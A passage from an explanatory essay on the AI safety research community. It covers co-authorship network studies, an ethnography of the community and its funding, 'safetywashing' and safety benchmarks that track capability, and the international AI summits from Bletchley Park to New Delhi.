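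Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group, either safety or ethics. In five steps from co-author to co-author, a safety researcher could reach 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers on average, somewhat below the 21.5 per cent reached with the group labels shuffled at random.

Another of their main findings, that a handful of people connect the two fields, is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, but the share was still 86.4 per cent in networks with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors. More than half of the authors they mapped also had at least some keywords from both fields. The study leaves out journals, company reports and online forums, where a lot of safety research appears.

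### Ahmed and colleagues on a closed community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied those forums in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in the online journal First Monday in 2024. Ahmed had presented the work in progress at a seminar of Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. She and her colleagues described a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They studied four places where it forms: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

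Ahmed and colleagues traced how a student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company and only later notice how much one community had shaped these choices. They also emphasized money. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for many of the community's organizations and projects. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt that year, but by then the community had members throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organizations. Paul Christiano, for example, took part in MIRI's workshops, co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at a US government AI centre.

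*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classifies the study as an ethnography and uses it to warn about intellectual monoculture in a field that relies on trust and reputation. As a remedy, it proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their evidence in a form outsiders can check.

The law professor Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thinks the charge of insularity is easier to answer. He argues that the community is hard to dismiss as an exclusive club because its members come from many countries and professions and include people with a financial interest in AI's success. However, he defines the community so broadly, including almost anyone with serious doubts about AI, that it is bound to look diverse. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an analysis of the community's own discussions, offers better evidence against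 monoculture. It found that the discussions turned towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT appeared, and that most contributors wrote about the whole range of risks instead of splitting into camps.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel groups in any depth, so their work can't show that AI safety is more closed than those groups. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers, which suggests at most a small difference between the two fields.

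The case about funding is stronger. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco area share offices, friends and sometimes partners with people at the companies they are supposed to check.

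Some of the insularity has practical causes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Others gave Krueger weaker reasons for avoiding academic conferences, such as not knowing how to write the papers.

The AI safety community has been closed to academics but open to AI companies, which is close to the worst combination. Calling it both insular and co-opted makes sense only if we specify which outsiders it has let in. Having donors and places to publish that are separate from AI companies protects researchers from company pressure to ask easier questions. That independence is what makes a critic worth listening to, by Holdo and Bengtsson's argument. Personal ties to companies weaken that independence, because criticizing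 a former colleague's employer can strain the relationship.

### Safetywashing

Safetywashing, like greenwashing, means using the language of safety without making anything safer. Transformer accuses AI companies of doing this when their leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it first. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications and commented more on how the papers would look than on whether they were right. A former researcher said claims about AI's benefits had to meet a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its drawbacks. These accounts are anonymous and concern only OpenAI, which may have changed since.

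Ren, Basart and colleagues also provided statistical evidence in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They combined dozens of language models' results on tests of general ability into one capability score per model, then checked how closely popular safety tests correlated with that score. Several did so very closely, including a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. If a larger model does better on such a test simply because it is larger, its maker can report ordinary commercial progress as progress in safety. But more capable models scored as more dangerous when tested on knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

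The correlation doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest. A model that interprets its instructions more accurately will cause fewer accidents, just as better brakes make a car both safer and easier to sell. Ren and colleagues argue that companies will make these improvements anyway, so money set aside for safety should go to problems that growth doesn't solve.

Defenders can also point out that tobacco companies denied the danger of their product, whereas AI companies have publicly warned about theirs and often publish safety research for free. Legislators can quote those warnings back to the companies. Not all of this research was for show. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that there was room for people whose research had no obvious commercial use, even as the business was starting up, though he suspected that this would be harder now.

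The argument is so hard to settle because "safety" now has a wider meaning. A company that only makes its chatbot more reliable can truthfully claim to be working on safety, which it could not have done when the word referred to superintelligence. It is more useful to ask whether a company has given anything up, such as a release date or a profitable feature, because of a risk its customers would never have noticed.

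### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments first used the word "safety" in its most alarming sense, then gradually moved away from it. In November 2023, Britain invited ministers and company heads to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety.

| Date | Place | Title | Emphasis of the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models |
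| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | "Safe, innovative and inclusive" AI |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | Access to AI and its use for development |

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley declaration with the European Union. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Most of them published something. Of the promises made in the summit series, this one is the most like Coca-Cola's promise about refrigerators, because it had a deadline, the Paris summit. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them. Silva and Oduro object that companies design the frameworks internally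 instead of through democratic deliberation.

At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration, though Britain objected partly because it did too little about national security. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute soon also dropped "safety" from its name. At the New Delhi summit, one of seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI".

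The change of host explains much of this. France wanted investment and India wanted poorer countries to share in the technology, and neither had promised to continue Britain's programme. Their agendas were also wider for good reason, since a country without computers or trained staff has more immediate problems than the control of superintelligence. But the change of host doesn't explain why Britain and the United States renamed their own institutes.

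The summits paid less attention to catastrophic risk as their agenda widened, because safety went from being the whole subject to one of several while heads of government still had only a day or two to meet. Some of the work continued outside the summits. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, and new editions came out shortly before both the Paris and New Delhi summits. The British institute also kept testing advanced models under its new name.
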